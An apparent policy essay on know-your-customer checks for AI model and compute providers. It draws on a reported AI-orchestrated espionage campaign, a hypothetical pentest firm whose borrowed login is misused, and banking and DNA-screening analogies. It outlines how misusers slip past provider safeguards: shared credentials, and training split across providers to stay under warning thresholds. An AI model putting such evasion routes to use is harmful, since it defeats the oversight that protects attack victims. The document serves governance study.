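When an AI provider closes a hosted account, the customer has no device to keep using. Finding the right accounts takes longer than closing them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that after detecting the Chinese campaign in 2025, the company spent ten days establishing its extent, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. The Paris Peace Forum cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents in which the fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes from entry to stealing data. A provider may therefore close an account quickly but still too late to protect the first victim.

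Customers can also switch suppliers. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that governments had moved from older spyware suppliers such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO, Cytrox and Candiru. Someone banned from one AI service can switch to another within minutes, although the replacement may be weaker.

AI may make spyware vendors harder to stop. According to another Atlantic Council analysis, AI lowers the cost of developing spyware, so vendors have less money to recover and sanctions are less likely to make them unprofitable. AI providers therefore have a direct reason to look for spyware vendors among their customers.

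### The range of lawful uses

Spyware has one main purpose, so a vendor that refuses to sell it to a ministry denies the ministry little else. A general AI model that finds flaws in software can also write a payroll program. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes the dilemma this creates for developers, who can release a model with dangerous abilities and risk misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

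The paper proposes GRAM, a training method that separates abilities such as virology and cybersecurity within a single model. A provider could then give different users different versions without training a separate model for each group, which would be far too expensive. The researchers tested GRAM on models with up to 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards.

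If the method works on larger models, a provider could refuse someone help with viruses without refusing help with payroll. Deciding whom to help would still be difficult in cybersecurity. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges wide deployment so that defenders can find and fix flaws quickly. A provider can therefore do harm by refusing too many people, a problem spyware vendors seldom face.

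### A vetted firm with a dishonest client

Suppose a security firm, Elm, employs 12 people who test companies' networks by trying to break into them. An AI provider checks Elm's director, registration and purpose, and gives Elm access to a strong hosted model with fewer restrictions. Elm lends a login to a client, Fir, so that Fir's staff can continue testing their own network. A manager at Fir uses the login to break into a competitor's network and steal its customer list.

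The identity check would not have caught anything, because Elm told the truth and the provider never dealt with Fir. It would have helped after the attack, when investigators could have asked Elm who had the login.

The loan would have breached the contract even before Fir attacked anyone. OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber allow only the customer's own staff to use the access. The customer may not share its login or sell access without written consent, and is responsible for everything done with its logins. These terms appear in English on OpenAI's Lithuanian application page, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*. OpenAI's help page also rules out extending the access to a firm's own clients.

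Someone would still have to discover that Elm had lent Fir its login. Elm must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorised use, and NSO Group says it requires a similar warning from its government customers. An agency that misused Pegasus would have to report itself. Elm would find it easier to report Fir, but it would also have to admit lending the login.

OpenAI's terms include an indemnity, unlike the clauses NSO published. If the competitor sued OpenAI, Elm would have to cover the damages and legal costs, without the usual limit on its liability. This gives Elm a strong reason to be careful, but a firm of 12 people might not be able to pay.

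Monitoring would have had the best chance of catching Fir in time. The provider might have noticed a new device, two people using one login or a sudden interest in an unfamiliar network. It would have learned less from the requests, because Elm's honest work also consists of breaking into networks. A test is lawful only if the network's owner has permitted it, and the model cannot verify that from a conversation.

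A provider could ask Elm to register each network before testing it, and could then flag requests aimed at any other network. Pegasus applies a similar limit when it checks a phone's country against the customer's licence. Elm's clients might object to the provider learning that Elm was testing their networks.

Cutting off access would prevent Fir's next attack but would not recover the customer list or any code the model had already written. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, so it would not need proof first. Suspending only the borrowed login would let Elm finish its work for other clients while the provider investigated.

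If Fir had instead claimed to own the competitor's network and hired Elm to test it, all the provider's safeguards would probably have failed, because Elm's own staff would have used the right devices and Elm would have registered the network in good faith. Elm could have prevented the attack by demanding proof that Fir controlled the network, so the provider should require vetted firms to check their clients and keep the evidence.

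Anthropic had a case resembling the borrowed login in April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, and kept using the model regularly until Bloomberg reported it later that month. Bloomberg's source said they had not used it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems. It had restricted the model to organisations it trusted, but apparently did not notice that forum members were using a contractor's login.

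### Checking who rents computing power

A check on large compute customers would have missed Fir, because a single break-in needs little computing power. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) addresses a different danger, that someone might train a powerful model without any government knowing. Microsoft had already suggested know-your-customer checks for AI, but this paper is the main source of the detailed proposals for compute providers.

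Under the proposed scheme, a provider would identify any customer about to exceed a set amount of computing, along with its owners and directors, and ask what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government. It would not need to read anyone's data, because it already counts chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) for billing.

Suppose the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top 8-bit speed performs about 2.85 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour:

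10²⁵ ÷ (2.85 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 3.5 million chip-hours

A customer with 5,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which here would come after about 15 and 23 days. If the customer instead rented 1,000 chips from each of five providers, each provider would count only 20 percent of the threshold in those 29 days, and none would issue a warning.

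Splitting a training run this way is becoming more practical because newer methods need fewer exchanges of data between chips, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Providers would struggle to detect a divided job without sharing information with each other. Egan and Heim foresaw this and the risk that competition law might restrict such sharing. They proposed official guidance and cryptographic methods that let companies identify their shared customers without disclosing the others.

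Ansari (2026) similarly concluded in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that KYC is straightforward for one provider and difficult across many. He also reviewed software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It has been 95 percent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists further responses to divided training, including lower limits on unmonitored clusters and help from internet providers or intelligence agencies. These would intrude on many more people than checking a few large customers would.

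Supporters disagree about how much KYC should achieve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) treats it as one part of a system that could halt dangerous training worldwide. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity checks, logging and revocable access for the most capable models, and bar downloads. That would keep such models visible, but it would also end open-weight releases at that level, which is a much larger step than checking customers.

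The most useful sceptical account is *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They point out that a model can become more capable after training if its user gives it better tools or more computing time. A check triggered only by large training runs would miss this. They also considered monitoring cloud customers, but doubted it would be legally and commercially workable on the necessary scale. They cite an objection that KYC for cloud providers conflicts with privacy law.

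Goemans and colleagues thought combining signals was more promising. The provider might inspect selected records if software flagged dangerous content while a customer's computing use rose sharply, unless the activity fitted the legitimate purpose of a verified user. That exception would spare honest security firms many false alarms, but it could also have shielded Fir from inspection, because Fir's requests would have looked like Elm's ordinary work.

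Google researchers warn that licensing or entry requirements can favour established companies. Their warning is more credible because Google would be among the beneficiaries. Egan and Heim expected the burden to be light because only a few large compute providers would reach their threshold. That argument is weaker if governments lower the threshold to catch jobs that have been split up, because smaller providers would then need compliance staff too.

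### What banking suggests

Banking is a better comparison than spyware for ordinary AI accounts. Banks have millions of customers, see their transactions and can freeze their accounts. Criminals also divide large payments among several banks. The banking history that Egan and Heim summarise is only partly encouraging.

American regulators did not enforce the main reporting law between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports. It also led more customers to evade reporting by splitting payments to stay below the $10,000 limit. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime. The episode is good evidence that penalties change what banks do, but it does not show how much money laundering the reports prevented.

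The costs are clearer. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide, according to Egan and Heim. The US figure is almost 180 times the 2024 budget of FinCEN, the agency that supervises these rules, which was $229 million. AI checks need not cost as much if they cover only large compute customers and restricted models, but a duty to identify every chatbot user would be closer in scale to the banking system.

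Shell companies remained a problem for FinCEN decades after the first rules. Egan and Heim hoped that a new requirement that American companies report their owners would also help compute providers, but FinCEN dropped it for domestic companies in March 2025.

Banking also has institutions that AI lacks. Financial intelligence units in 166 countries and territories exchange information through the Egmont Group, while an AI provider that finds a suspicious customer may have no specialised agency to report to. Without one, a reporting duty could produce many reports that nobody is equipped to read.

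### DNA, nuclear material and firearms

Other writers compare AI with dangerous materials. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) argues that computing power has a wider mix of good and bad uses than nuclear material or even DNA synthesis tools. This is a reason for caution about strict licensing, because applying a rule suited to enriched uranium to chips would burden weather forecasters and film studios.

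A gun dealer checks the buyer once and usually cannot see or stop what happens next. Selling a chip outright is similar, but a provider that hosts its model keeps control of it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not be checked at all.

DNA synthesis is a closer match for one kind of AI misuse. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the customer and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. No equivalent list exists for requests to test a network, because the same request may be lawful for one customer and criminal for another.

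Goemans and colleagues treat DNA screening as an addition to controls on AI. They cite the US government's AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to order DNA from suppliers with robust screening. Screening could stop someone who had used an open-weight model to plan a biological attack, even if no AI company had seen the conversation.
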